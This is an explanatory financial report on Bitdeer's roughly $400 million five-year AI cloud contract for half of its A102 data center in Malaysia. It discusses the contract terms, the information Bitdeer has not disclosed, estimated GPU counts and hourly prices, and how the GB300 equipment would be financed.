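# Bitdeer's $400 million AI computing contract in Malaysia

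## What is Bitdeer, and what does an AI cloud company sell?

Bitdeer Technologies Group is a Singapore-based company that mines bitcoin, designs mining machines and rents out computers for artificial intelligence (AI). On 19 August 2026 it announced a five-year contract for about half of A102, a data center it is preparing in Malaysia. It expects the contract to bring in about $400 million. Most of Bitdeer's revenue still comes from bitcoin, and the contract belongs to its AI cloud business, which is younger and much smaller. That business buys graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that do many calculations at once, and rents them to customers who train and run AI models.

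### Origins and control

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger. The winner earns new bitcoin, and a miner's chance of winning depends on how many calculations its machines can do per second compared with everyone else's. The machines use chips that can do only this kind of calculation. Electricity is the largest cost of running them.

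Bitdeer began as part of Bitmain, a maker of mining machines that Jihan Wu co-founded in 2013. According to Bitdeer's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Bitmain moved several businesses into a new company in January 2021 and distributed the shares to its own shareholders. Those businesses mined bitcoin, ran other people's mining machines for a fee and sold computing power to small investors. Wu left Bitmain the same month and became Bitdeer's chairman. He has also been its chief executive since March 2024.

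Bitdeer listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in April 2023 by merging with Blue Safari Group Acquisition Corp., a listed shell company. Wu kept control through his interest in a class of shares that carry ten votes each. In April 2026 he had 69.5% of the votes with 19.5% of the shares, so outside shareholders have little power to stop or redirect the move into AI.

Bitdeer is a large bitcoin miner and has grown quickly. Fortune's profile *Bitdeer* put its share of the world's bitcoin mining power at about 7% in March 2026. TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Nears 9% of Bitcoin Block Rewards After Sixfold Share Gain* (2026) estimates that by July the company was collecting 8.7% of all newly issued block rewards, up from just under 2% a year earlier.

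### Lines of business

The table below compares Bitdeer's revenue for 2025, from its annual report, with its revenue for the second quarter of 2026, from the results that Bitdeer (2026) published on 10 August. The company changed accounting standards between the two periods, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Business | What Bitdeer does | Revenue, full year 2025 | Revenue, second quarter 2026 |
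|---|---|---|---|
| Self-mining | Mines for its own account in its own data centers | $396.0 million | $168.4 million |
| Co-mining | Mines for its own account in other companies' data centers | No separate line | $25.0 million |
| Mining machines | Designs machines under the Sealminer brand and sells some of them | About $109 million | $0.4 million |
| General and membership hosting | Houses and runs customers' mining machines | $96.2 million | $15.6 million |
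| Cloud hash rate | Sells the output of its mining machines by subscription | $2.1 million | $3.7 million |
| AI cloud | Rents out GPUs | $6.8 million | $14.0 million |
| Colocation | Rents out powered and cooled space for tenants' own computers | None | None |

Machine sales almost disappeared because Bitdeer moved its whole stock of chips and finished Sealminers into its own mining operations during the first half of 2026. Colocation had earned nothing by the end of June, but Bitdeer signed a 16-year lease for its site at Tydal, Norway, in early August.

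### What a miner has and what it lacks

Bitcoin miners have good reasons to look for other income. The reward they earn for each block halves about every four years. It fell to 3.125 bitcoin in April 2024 and will fall to 1.5625 in 2028. The price of bitcoin is also unstable and fell by more than half between October 2025 and February 2026. A customer who signs a multi-year AI contract agrees to pay for computing capacity regardless of bitcoin's price.

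A miner's most valuable asset for AI is a working connection to the electricity grid, because developers of AI data centers struggle to find enough power and new connections take years. When Bitdeer (2025) announced a 300-megawatt site at Niles, Ohio, in autumn 2025, the local utility aimed to supply it in the first quarter of 2029. By the end of March 2026, Bitdeer already had 1,744 megawatts connected at ten data centers in the United States, Norway, Bhutan, Ethiopia and Malaysia. It paid an average of about $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity in 2025. Bitdeer also has some experience with cooling, since it builds water-cooled mining machines and had converted 100 megawatts of its Texas site to water cooling by October 2025.

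A mining hall is still very different from an AI data center. Miners can switch their machines off when power is scarce or expensive and lose only the bitcoin they would have earned. Bitdeer has told investors that backup generators are not worth their cost to a miner. AI customers usually require guaranteed uptime, and an outage can bring contractual penalties. AI computers also use more power per square meter and need far better networking than mining machines, which exchange little data. GPUs training a single model exchange results constantly, so slow links leave expensive chips idle.

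Converting a mine can mean removing it and building an AI data center in its place. Bitdeer started dismantling its small 13-megawatt mine at Wenatchee, Washington, in March 2026 and planned to finish an AI data center there by the end of the year. By the end of July it had removed the mine, but it had decided to redesign the data center for Nvidia's latest GPUs and no longer gave a completion date.

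Bitdeer makes its own mining chips but has to buy GPUs, which it does through individual purchase orders. It has no long-term supply agreement that guarantees quantity or price, so a supplier can charge more for the next order or decline it. Bitdeer has also had to find customers and build software to share out GPUs among them and their jobs. In its annual report, it acknowledged that it has a "limited track record" in AI infrastructure and that it has competitors with more money, more mature software and closer relationships with GPU suppliers.

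Bitdeer's power advantage does not obviously carry over to Malaysia, where it has no mine to convert and leases its data center capacity. There it competes mainly on its ability to obtain GPUs, run them reliably and find customers, which are the parts of its business where it has the least experience.

### Renting out chips and renting out space

An AI cloud provider first builds, converts or leases a building with enough power and cooling. It then orders GPUs, usually as complete servers or racks. One current product, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, links 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled rack. By the end of 2025 Bitdeer had bought or ordered 64 Nvidia systems of six types for about $56 million.

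Engineers then connect the racks to power, cooling and the network, load the software and check that the GPUs work together under heavy use. Customers may also run tests before they commit, so a data center full of GPUs can go some time without earning revenue. In September 2025 Bitdeer had 584 GPUs in its cloud, of which customers had subscribed to 501. The rest were newly installed, and prospective users were still trying them out.

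Finally, the provider rents out the machines, which customers use over a network. Some customers subscribe for a fixed period, and others pay for what they use. Bitdeer also offers a library of more than 50 open-source AI models and a service that schedules work across many GPUs, so customers can rent a bare cluster or a more finished tool.

In colocation, the landlord supplies only space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings and operates its own computers. Bitdeer's October 2025 plans included both colocation and a model in which it owns the GPUs, which it called "AI factory operations". It intended to pursue the two side by side or in combination.

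The main difference between them is who pays for the chips and who loses money when the chips lose value. A colocation tenant buys the GPUs, so if Nvidia releases something much better two years later, the tenant owns outdated equipment and still owes rent. The landlord has not spent money on GPUs, but it faces other risks, such as a tenant that cannot pay or a new generation of computers that needs more power and cooling than the building can deliver.

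An AI cloud provider buys the GPUs itself. It can charge far more than it could for data center space alone, but it has to recover the cost of the GPUs before newer chips or excess capacity push rents down. A long contract moves part of that risk to the customer, who promises to keep paying an agreed price while the market changes. But if the customer defaults, or when the term ends, the provider is left with used GPUs and must accept the going rate for them. With short rentals that can happen within months, which is one reason a five-year commitment is attractive to a company in Bitdeer's position.

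### Megawatts, commitments and run rates

Data center companies describe their sites by electrical power more often than by floor area. A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures the rate at which a site uses electricity rather than the total it uses. Bitdeer reported using 2,537,000 megawatt-hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to a steady draw of about 1,160 megawatts.

An IT megawatt is a megawatt available to the computers after cooling and other overhead. At Tydal, Bitdeer plans to get 121 IT megawatts out of 133 megawatts of total capacity. Anyone who mistakes total megawatts for IT megawatts will overestimate how many GPUs a site can hold.

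Energization is the point at which a data center first receives the power to run its computers, which may not have been installed yet. The dates in Bitdeer's July 2026 site list are for usable power and, according to a footnote, are "independent of tenant equipment delivery", so a site can meet its date months before it first earns revenue.

Customers often sign an offtake commitment, a promise to buy a set amount of capacity for a set period, before the capacity exists. Bitdeer had such agreements for A102 "ahead of energization", according to Benzinga's *Bitdeer Trending on July Update, New Co-Mining Agreement With Soluna* (2026). The commitment helps the provider borrow because a lender can see where repayment should come from. Its value depends on the customer's ability to pay and the provider's ability to deliver on time.

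Some customers also pay in advance, and the provider can use that money to buy the equipment that will serve them. Bitdeer generally seeks prepayments that cover more than half of the capital expenditure on an AI cloud contract, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Secures $400M Malaysia AI Contract, Targets 350 MW by 2028*. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, cooling systems and GPUs. Accountants treat a prepayment as a debt to the customer, called deferred revenue, until the provider delivers the service. Bitdeer had about $115 million of deferred revenue across all its businesses on 30 June 2026.

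A company's pipeline is the possible contracts it is discussing but has not signed. In August 2026, TheEnergyMag reported that Bitdeer's AI cloud pipeline was worth more than $2 billion and covered about 24.5 megawatts. Bitdeer also publishes a figure for "pipeline capacity", which counts data centers with secured power that are still under construction or negotiation, not customer contracts. That figure was 1,228 megawatts at the end of July, and much of it was for bitcoin mining or had no settled use.

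Once a customer signs, Bitdeer moves the expected revenue from its pipeline to its backlog, which is its estimate of revenue still to come from signed AI cloud commitments. The backlog shrinks as the company delivers the service and records the revenue. A five-year contract for $400 million would add $400 million to the backlog on the day of signing. If the payments were even, that amount would fall by $20 million a quarter once service began.

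The annualized run rate, which Bitdeer calls ARR, is easier to misread because it projects current contracted GPU revenue over twelve months. Bitdeer's run rate was about $43 million in March 2026 and $69 million in April, yet the AI cloud had recorded only $3.7 million of revenue in the first quarter, a gap that CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miner Bitdeer mined 921 BTC* pointed out. The run rate held at about $69 million in May, according to Bitdeer (2026), and reached $76 million in June, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer’s Bitcoin Output Climbs to 990*. Second-quarter revenue was $14.0 million, or $56 million annualized. Contracts that start partway through a quarter probably account for some of the difference. In a growing business, the run rate will normally be ahead of revenue, and it describes a full year only if customers stay and the GPUs keep working.

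### The AI cloud before the August contract

At the end of July 2026, Bitdeer listed one AI cloud site as online, a leased 2-megawatt facility in Cyberjaya, a technology district south of Kuala Lumpur. It had been running since November 2025. Another 9.5 megawatts in Cyberjaya, the same size as A102, was in progress. Bitdeer may also rent out GPUs elsewhere, because it was already earning AI cloud revenue in 2024, before the site opened. The site was a tiny part of a company with 1,752 megawatts online.

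Bitdeer's AI cloud brought in $14.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.3 million a year earlier, but was still making a small gross loss. It accounted for about 6% of the company's revenue for the quarter. Bitdeer brought in $193 million from mining bitcoin for its own account.

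## What did Bitdeer and its customer agree to in August 2026?

Bitdeer has not published the contract. Most public information about it comes from a press release that Bitdeer (2026) issued on 19 August in the name of Bitdeer AI, the group's AI cloud unit. On 31 August, Bitdeer (2026) announced that it had also sold the other half of A102.

| | First half of A102 | Second half of A102 |
|---|---|---|
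| Announced | 19 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Capacity | About 50% of 9.5 megawatts | The remainder |
| Length | Five years | Five years |
| Total expected revenue | About $400 million | About $400 million, judging by the total of over $800 million for the site |
| Customer | Unnamed, "of high credit quality" | Unnamed, with no statement about credit |
| Start of service | First quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2027 |
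| Size of prepayment | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### The terms of the first contract

Half of 9.5 megawatts is 4.75 megawatts, but Bitdeer gave the customer's share only as a percentage of the site and did not give a number of GPUs. A102 can also provide what Bitdeer calls data hosting. The company said a contract's value per megawatt depends partly on the mix of services, but did not give the mix for this one. Bitdeer counts the revenue as AI cloud revenue, so the customer is probably renting Bitdeer's GPUs and not just space for its own.

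If service begins on schedule and the five years run from that date, the contract will end in early 2032. Bitdeer has not mentioned an option to renew.

Spread evenly over five years, $400 million is $80 million a year. That would roughly double the revenue of Bitdeer's AI cloud, which brought in $20.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). But Bitdeer calls the $400 million "total expected revenue", which is weaker than a guaranteed minimum. The company has not explained how it calculated the figure. It could be the sum of fixed payments that the customer owes regardless of use, or it could include an assumption about how much the customer will use.

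Bitdeer described the customer as "of high credit quality," meaning that it is likely to pay what it owes. Bitdeer did not cite a credit rating, though agencies such as Moody's and S&P publish them for many large borrowers. It also did not say whether the company that signed the contract is the one with good credit. Large groups often sign through subsidiaries, and a parent company does not have to pay a subsidiary's bills unless it has guaranteed them.

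Bitdeer expects revenue and related costs from the contract to start in the first quarter of 2027, when service begins. Any prepayment would arrive before then.

### A tight schedule

As of 31 August, Bitdeer expected to energize A102 in the first quarter of 2027, the same quarter in which it expects to start earning revenue, so there is little room for delay. Its second-quarter results, published nine days before the contract, had listed a 9.5-megawatt site in Cyberjaya, very probably A102, as expected to be ready for service in the fourth quarter of 2026. Bitdeer did not explain the difference. The power may be arriving later than planned, or the company may be using "energization" and "ready for service" for different stages of the work.

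Bitdeer plans to have A201, a larger data center in Johor Bahru in southern Malaysia, ready for service in January 2027 and live with all its equipment in April, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* (2026). That allows about three months to install the equipment and bring it into service. A102 is less than half the size and may go faster, but if it took as long, it would need power at the very beginning of January to serve its customers before the end of March.

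### What the executives said, and how the shares moved

Retainna Lin, Bitdeer's vice president of AI cloud, said that the company had joined a competitive process later than other providers and "delivered ahead of them", which allowed the customer to keep to its timetable. The GPUs could not yet have been running at A102, which had no power in August, so Lin most likely meant that Bitdeer was the first to offer capacity by a date that suited the customer. If so, the customer chose Bitdeer at least partly for speed and would lose that benefit if the service started late. Lin did not name the other bidders or say how their prices compared.

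Michael Potter, Bitdeer's chief financial officer, called the contract's terms "a good indication of the discipline we apply to deploying capital" and pointed out that the company had found a customer for half the building before the power was on. Investors cannot check the claim about discipline from the release, because Bitdeer did not say how much it will spend to serve this customer or how much of that the customer will pay up front.

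Bitdeer's shares rose 7% that day to close at $9.63, TheEnergyMag reported. The company had about 272 million shares at the end of June, so a gain of roughly 63 cents a share added about $170 million to its market value. That is a large response to $400 million of revenue, most of which will go to costs if the contract is like the rest of Bitdeer's business. Investors may also have been responding to the pipeline of more than $2 billion and the target of 350 megawatts of AI cloud capacity that Bitdeer announced in the same release. Bitcoin miners' shares also tend to move with the price of bitcoin.

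### The sale of the other half

On 19 August Bitdeer was still negotiating over the rest of A102. Its announcement that the site had sold out is dated 31 August on its website and 1 September in Singapore. The commitments at the site, including the first, all have five-year terms and total expected revenue of over $800 million. The two halves of the site are similar and have similar expected revenue, which suggests that Bitdeer got about the same price for both.

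Bitdeer did not say whether the buyer was the same. It wrote of "commitments" in the plural, but one customer can sign two contracts, and several customers may have split the second half. It also called A102 a "multi-customer facility", but that phrase describes what the building can accommodate, and Bitdeer had already used it on 19 August, when it had announced only one customer.

If one customer has taken the whole site, a single default could stop all $800 million. If there are two or more, one could fail while the others kept paying, but the later buyers' credit would be unknown. Bitdeer vouched for the first customer's credit but made no such statement about the second half.

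In the legal notice at the end of the second release, Bitdeer listed the description of A102 as fully contracted and the "expected five-year terms" of the commitments as forward-looking statements. US securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits when such statements turn out to be wrong. Lawyers draft these lists broadly, so the wording is only weak evidence that anything was still unsettled. In an operating update on 16 September, Bitdeer repeated that it had contracted all the GPU capacity at A102, according to Insider Monkey's *Bitdeer (BTDR) Fully Contracts A102. Can Signed Demand Become Profitable AI Revenue?*.

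On 19 August, Bitdeer put its pipeline of possible contracts at more than $2 billion, a figure that included the unsold half of A102. It gave the same figure on 31 August, after signing about $400 million of that pipeline. New prospects may have replaced the signed contract, or the first figure may have been well above $2 billion.

### What an offtake commitment can bind a customer to

Contracts described as "commitments" differ widely in how firmly they bind the customer. In a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes the agreed price whether or not it uses the service. Other contracts let the customer leave after giving notice, sometimes for a fee. According to the prospectus for its 2025 stock market listing, the US AI cloud company CoreWeave has long-term customers who sign take-or-pay contracts and others who rent GPUs on demand and pay for what they use. The long-term contracts brought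 in 96% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024.

The difference matters when prices fall. Suppose the first A102 customer pays $80 million a year, and after two years newer chips halve the market rent for its GPUs. The customer could then get the same computing elsewhere for $40 million a year.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer would still owe Bitdeer $240 million for the remaining three years. If it could leave on three months' notice, it would owe only $20 million more. Even if Bitdeer found a replacement at once, the new customer would pay about $110 million over the rest of the term, so Bitdeer would collect about $130 million instead of $240 million, though its GPUs would have cost the same.

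Many arrangements are possible between these two. A contract might set a minimum payment of, say, 70% of the expected amount. In the same example, the customer would then owe at least $168 million over the last three years, and Bitdeer could try to rent out whatever the customer left unused. An early termination fee makes leaving expensive without forbidding it, and a large prepayment discourages leaving if the provider can keep the money.

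Even a strict take-or-pay contract binds the customer only if the provider delivers the service. Contracts of this kind often set a deadline for delivering the GPUs. A provider that misses it may have to give a discount or pay a penalty, and after a long enough delay the customer may be free to cancel. Outages after service begins can also reduce the bill.

The customer could also stop paying. Bitdeer would then have a legal claim, but it might recover very little if the customer were bankrupt, so the customer's credit matters as much as the wording of the contract.

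Bitdeer calls the A102 deal a "long term offtake commitment". The phrase suggests that the customer cannot freely leave the contract, since it would be an odd description to give investors if the customer could. But Bitdeer did not call the deal take-or-pay in either announcement, and it did not say how much of the $400 million the customer would owe if it used none of the computing capacity.

### What Bitdeer has not disclosed

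The most obvious omission is the customer's name. Without it, nobody outside the deal can look up the customer's accounts or judge whether it will still need these GPUs in 2031. Customers often ask suppliers to keep their names private, so the omission is not suspicious in itself. Earlier the same month, however, Bitdeer did identify the tenant for its lease at Tydal, Norway, as a subsidiary of a company called Volta. TheEnergyMag reported that the credit support proposed for that lease was still subject to conditions. Bitdeer has not said whether A102 has any credit support, such as a bank guarantee or a promise from a parent company.

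Bitdeer has not disclosed the minimum payments or the customer's termination rights, so it is unclear how much of the $400 million is secure. The company has also not said what it would owe for late delivery, which matters because it expects the site to receive power and start generating revenue in the same quarter.

Bitdeer gave no prepayment figure for either half of the site and did not say that any money had arrived. The subheading of its first release described the A102 deal as in line with its aim of covering more than 50% of capital expenditure with prepayments. That aim applies only "as a general matter", so it does not show that this customer has paid for more than half of the equipment. The 50% is a share of capital expenditure, which Bitdeer has not disclosed for this contract, not of the $400 million.

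Bitdeer has not given the date of the contract, saying only that the customer had signed "recently". It also has not said whether the price is fixed for all five years or how much uptime it has promised.

### What has come out since

Later updates, including EconoTimes's October report on Bitdeer's September figures, have given no further terms for the A102 contracts. Bitdeer's AI cloud backlog was $900 million in August, including $800 million from A102. By the end of September the backlog had grown to $2.9 billion, mainly because of new commitments at A201, and A102's share had fallen to a little over a quarter.

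EconoTimes reported that Bitdeer, when it released its third-quarter results on 10 November, cautioned that the backlog may not indicate future revenue, because revenue depends on the data centers getting power, the GPUs being installed and customers keeping their commitments. All three conditions apply to A102, where service has not started.

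## How much computing does the $400 million pay for?

Bitdeer has not said how many GPUs the first A102 customer will get, but it has published the power and planned number of racks for another site in Malaysia. If A102 is similar, the customer's half has room for about 2,000 GPUs, and $400 million works out at about $4.50 per GPU-hour over the five years. This estimate depends heavily on how much of the site's power reaches the computers, and reasonable assumptions give prices from $3.84 to about $6.

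### Location and ownership

Bitdeer's two announcements give A102's location only as "Malaysia". A trade report, w.media's *Bitdeer AI expects US$ 800 million revenue from Johor data center* (2026), puts it in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Bitdeer's regular lists of its sites point to Cyberjaya, nearly 300 kilometers to the northwest.

In its update for May, Bitdeer (2026) listed a 9.5-megawatt AI cloud site in Cyberjaya as in progress and listed no site in Johor. By the end of July, the list included both that site and a separate 21.7-megawatt one in Johor Bahru, the state capital. Neither list includes the name A102, so matching it to the Cyberjaya site relies on size, purpose and timing, but Bitdeer has no other 9.5-megawatt site.

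A102 is much more likely to be in Cyberjaya than in Johor. The report placing it in Johor probably comes from a mix-up. When Bitdeer announced on 31 August that A102 had sold out, it added that it was now concentrating on its Johor Bahru site, and w.media's article follows that release closely. A Bitdeer-supplied picture in the article has a caption placing A102 in Johor, but w.media may have written the caption itself.

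Another company probably owns the building. In the May list, Bitdeer marked the 9.5 megawatts as "capacity under lease arrangement" but did not name a landlord. In the end-of-July list in Bitdeer's second-quarter results, the mark was missing from the 9.5 megawatts but remained on the company's two other Malaysian sites. Bitdeer did not explain the difference, which could be a mistake or could mean the arrangement had changed. If Bitdeer is still a tenant, it may depend on the landlord for some of the work needed to get power and cooling running.

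Bitdeer describes A102 as a liquid-cooled building designed around one product, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72.

### Inside a GB300 rack

The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors that Nvidia designed to work as a single computer. The GPUs are from the Blackwell Ultra generation. According to Nvidia's specifications, each has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, or about 20 terabytes per rack.

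A GPU can work quickly only on data in its own memory. An AI model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 500 gigabytes even if each parameter is compressed to four bits. That is more than one of these GPUs can hold. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and it needs more as the number of users and the length of their requests grow. A provider therefore has to spread a large model over several GPUs, which must exchange results at every step.

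The links between GPUs determine how well they work together. Within a rack, each GPU can send about 900 gigabytes a second to the others over Nvidia's NVLink connections. The usual network between racks carries about 100 gigabytes a second per GPU. Engineers therefore try to keep the GPUs that communicate most in the same rack, and the GPUs in 28 racks can do more than the same number in small, separate servers.

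Packing so many chips together concentrates their heat. Each GPU can draw up to 1,400 watts, so a rack's 72 GPUs can use about 100 kilowatts. With the processors, switches and other parts, a full rack draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as a typical rack of ordinary servers.

Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Removing 140 kilowatts with air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius would require a flow of nearly 8 cubic meters a second through the cabinet, compared with a little over 2 liters a second for water. The GB300 NVL72 therefore runs liquid through metal plates on its hottest chips and uses fans to cool the remaining parts. The building needs pipes, pumps and heat exchangers to match, so an older data center without them would have to be refitted before it could house these racks.

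Bitdeer has some experience with such machines. In January 2026 it launched a service in Malaysia on the GB200 NVL72, the predecessor of the GB300 version, and in May it put two GB300 racks into production. The first A102 contract alone probably requires more than 20 GB300 racks.

The GB300 will no longer be Nvidia's newest system when service begins. In January 2026 Nvidia said its partners would start selling the next one, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in the second half of the year. Both systems have 72 GPUs per rack, with the same amount of memory on each. But Nvidia rates each Rubin GPU at about 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second when running a model, compared with about 15 quadrillion for each GPU in the GB300, and the Rubin GPU's memory is nearly three times as fast. Nvidia plans to follow it with Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027.

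The customer is committing until about 2032 to chips that will be one generation old at the start and probably several generations old by the end. Older GPUs remain useful, and many customers care more about getting capacity on a known date than about having the latest chips.

### An estimate of the number of GPUs

Bitdeer plans to install 128 GB300 NVL72 racks in a Johor Bahru building with 21.7 megawatts of IT capacity. That is about 170 kilowatts per rack, some 30 kilowatts more than each rack draws. The difference probably covers storage, network equipment, ordinary servers and a safety margin, but the 128 racks may also not fill the building.

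Half of A102 is 4.75 megawatts, enough for 28 racks, or 2,016 GPUs, at 170 kilowatts per rack. At 140 kilowatts per rack, which leaves almost nothing for other equipment, the total rises to 33 racks, or 2,376 GPUs. The lower estimate is more realistic because it follows Bitdeer's plan for the same product in the same country.

Both figures assume that the customer has exactly half of the site, but Bitdeer said "approximately 50%". At 170 kilowatts per rack, the customer would have 25 racks with 45% of the site and 30 with 55%. This uncertainty matters less for estimating the price because the other half has also been sold. The whole building has room for 56 racks and should bring in slightly more than $800 million, so the average price across the site is almost the same as the estimate for the first contract, however the customers divided the space.

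A cluster of 2,000 GPUs is large for most companies but small for a leading AI developer, which may have hundreds of thousands. The 2,016 GPUs would need about two months to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A GB300 GPU can perform about 5 quadrillion operations a second in the 8-bit format that developers often use for training. The two-month figure assumes that the GPUs run at 40% of that speed, a reasonable rate for a large training job.

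Bitdeer has not said what the computing is for. The customer may use the GPUs to train large models, or only to run existing models for its own users or adapt them to particular tasks.

### From total revenue to an hourly price

If payments are spread evenly, the contract pays $80 million a year for 4.75 megawatts, or about $16.8 million per megawatt per year. This is the most reliable figure for comparison with other deals because it does not depend on the number of GPUs.

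It also fits Bitdeer's other sales efforts. The pipeline Bitdeer reported on 19 August works out to roughly $82 million per megawatt over the life of the contracts, compared with about $84 million for the first A102 contract. The figures are similar partly because the pipeline includes the unsold half of A102, but most of the pipeline was for capacity elsewhere. Bitdeer evidently hoped for similar prices there, unless those contracts were for a different length of time.

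Rental companies usually quote prices per GPU-hour, meaning the use of one GPU for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so 2,016 GPUs provide about 17.7 million GPU-hours a year. At $80 million a year, that comes to $4.53 per GPU-hour. With 2,376 GPUs, the price falls to $3.84. At $4.53, the two-month training run described above would cost about $13 million.

These prices hold only if every GPU is available all the time. If the customer used the GPUs 70% of the time, it would pay about $6.47 for each hour a GPU was in use. The price probably also covers networking, storage and support.

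### How much of the 9.5 megawatts reaches the computers

The calculation so far treats 9.5 megawatts as power for the computers alone, which Bitdeer has not confirmed. Its site lists give IT power for Johor Bahru (21.7 megawatts) but total power for Tydal, Norway. The 9.5 megawatts are labeled only by the table's general heading, "electrical capacity".

The 9.5 megawatts may well be the IT load, because landlords of large data centers usually lease space by IT load and Bitdeer had marked this capacity as leased. But Benzinga described A201, the Johor Bahru site, as having 21.7 megawatts of "IT load" and in the same passage called A102 simply a 9.5-megawatt facility, which is a hint that the 9.5 megawatts may not be IT load.

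If the figure includes cooling and other overhead, the customer gets fewer GPUs for the same money. The table below shows this for half of the site at $80 million a year. The middle row uses the ratio Bitdeer plans at Tydal, Norway, where 121 of 133 megawatts will reach the computers. Cooling takes more energy in Malaysia's heat, so the last row assumes overhead adds 30% to the computers' power demand.

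| What the 9.5 megawatts include | IT power for the customer | At 170 kW per rack | At 140 kW per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only | 4.75 MW | 2,016 GPUs, $4.53 an hour | 2,376 GPUs, $3.84 an hour |
| Overhead in the same proportion as at Tydal | 4.32 MW | 1,800 GPUs, $5.07 an hour | 2,160 GPUs, $4.23 an hour |
| Overhead equal to 30% of the computers' demand | 3.65 MW | 1,512 GPUs, $6.04 an hour | 1,872 GPUs, $4.88 an hour |

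All of these are estimates. Bitdeer could settle most of the uncertainty by publishing the number of racks.

### Could part of the contract be hosting?

Because A102 can also house customers' own computers, some of the $400 million might be rent for space and power. Rent cannot be most of it, because hosting earns far less per megawatt. Bitdeer's lease at Tydal should bring in about $4.7 billion over 16 years for 121 IT megawatts, or $2.4 million per megawatt per year. The A102 contract brings in seven times as much per megawatt. The Tydal tenant pays for electricity separately, but including it would add only about $1 million per megawatt per year, based on 8,760 megawatt-hours at $115 each.

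A small amount of hosting would raise the implied price of the GPUs. If the customer used a fifth of its space for its own machines and paid the Tydal rate for that space, hosting would account for only $2.3 million of the $80 million a year. The other $77.7 million would pay for 22 racks of Bitdeer's GPUs, each using 170 kilowatts, at about $5.60 per GPU-hour. If half the space were for hosting, the price would be over $8 per GPU-hour, which is hard to believe for a five-year contract.

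Bitdeer's later descriptions also suggest little or no hosting. In late August, TheEnergyMag, citing Bitdeer's July update, reported that half of the site was under signed "cloud contracts". Bitdeer then announced that it had sold the whole site "for AI Cloud business", and in September it referred to the contracted capacity as GPU capacity, according to Insider Monkey. The customer is probably using all or nearly all of its share for rented GPUs.

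### How the price compares with the rental market

The estimated price at A102, $4.53 per GPU-hour, is nearly twice what Bitdeer has been getting for its existing GPUs. At the end of May, outside customers were subscribing to 3,305 of them at an annualized run rate of about $69 million, or $2.38 per GPU-hour.

Most of the difference probably comes from the equipment. The existing fleet includes H100s and H200s, which are one generation older than Blackwell chips and much less powerful. The two new GB300 racks hold 144 GPUs, about 3% of the fleet at the time, so the average is a poor guide to what a GB300 earns. At the end of September, Bitdeer had 4,328 GPUs and a run rate of about $86 million, according to EconoTimes. The new site, A102, would add about 4,000 GPUs and $160 million a year.

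Bitdeer's income per GPU also rose. Between the end of July and the end of August, its run rate increased 13%, from $76 million to $86 million, while the number of GPUs increased only 2%. The company may have raised its prices. It may also have rented out GPUs that it had been using itself, because its utilization rate counts internal and external use together.

Market prices depend heavily on the length of the rental, because providers charge short-term customers extra for the risk that the GPU will be idle after they leave. In 2025, CoreWeave publicly listed four GB200s at $42 an hour, or $10.50 per GPU-hour. It offered discounts of up to 60% to customers who reserved capacity, which would bring the price as low as $4.20 per GPU-hour.

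The estimate for A102 is close to that discounted price and far below the hourly one, as expected for a five-year commitment. This is only a rough check, because the GB200 is a slightly weaker product and the price list is more than a year old. Rental prices can change a lot in a year as new chips arrive and demand changes.

The fairest comparison would be with other five-year GB300 contracts from the second half of 2026, but providers and customers usually keep their prices private. An older contract suggests that Bitdeer got a good price. The bitcoin miner IREN's five-year GB300 deal with Microsoft, signed in November 2025, comes to about $9.7 million per IT megawatt per year. Even if all of A102's 9.5 megawatts are for computers, Bitdeer's customer is paying about 70% more per megawatt.

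Several things could explain the gap. Microsoft was buying about 40 times as much capacity and could bargain harder, and GPUs may have become scarcer in the nine months between the two deals. Bitdeer's customer also seems to have valued speed. A large prepayment would make the price even more surprising, because customers who pay early normally expect a discount.

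## How will the equipment be paid for, and can the contract make a profit?

The equipment for the first A102 contract probably costs between $113 million and $175 million, and Bitdeer wants its customer to supply more than half of that in advance. At those prices, the contract could earn roughly $64 million to $207 million over five years, before tax and head-office costs. These are estimates because Bitdeer has not published a budget for the site. A default halfway through could turn the lower figure into a loss. Bitdeer is losing money and has relied heavily on borrowing and share sales in 2026.

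### Where the money is supposed to come from

In its 19 August announcement, Bitdeer said it would pay for its AI cloud sites with customer prepayments, operating cash flow and loans secured on contracted revenue. That plan covers the whole expansion to 350 megawatts. Bitdeer did not say how much each source would contribute at A102.

Prepayments are valuable because a supplier wants to be paid for the racks months before the racks generate revenue. If the equipment costs $113 million to $175 million, half of that is about $56 million to $88 million, or 14% to 22% of the expected revenue.

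Operating cash flow is currently a weak source of funding. Bitdeer's operations used $158.5 million of cash in the second quarter of 2026, according to its results. This figure includes electricity bills but excludes the proceeds from selling the bitcoin Bitdeer earns, which it records under investing activities. Bitcoin sales brought in $195.5 million, about $37 million more than operations used. But Bitdeer also spent $266.0 million on capital expenditure that quarter, of which $150.0 million went to making its own mining machines and the rest to data centers, GPUs and freight. Over the first half of the year, operations used about $103 million more than bitcoin sales brought in.

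Most of the money A102 needs beyond the prepayments will therefore have to come from loans or Bitdeer's existing cash. In a typical loan of this kind, the borrower puts the racks and the customer contract into a separate subsidiary, and the customer pays into an account the lender controls. Running costs come out of the account first, then interest and repayments, and the parent company gets what is left.

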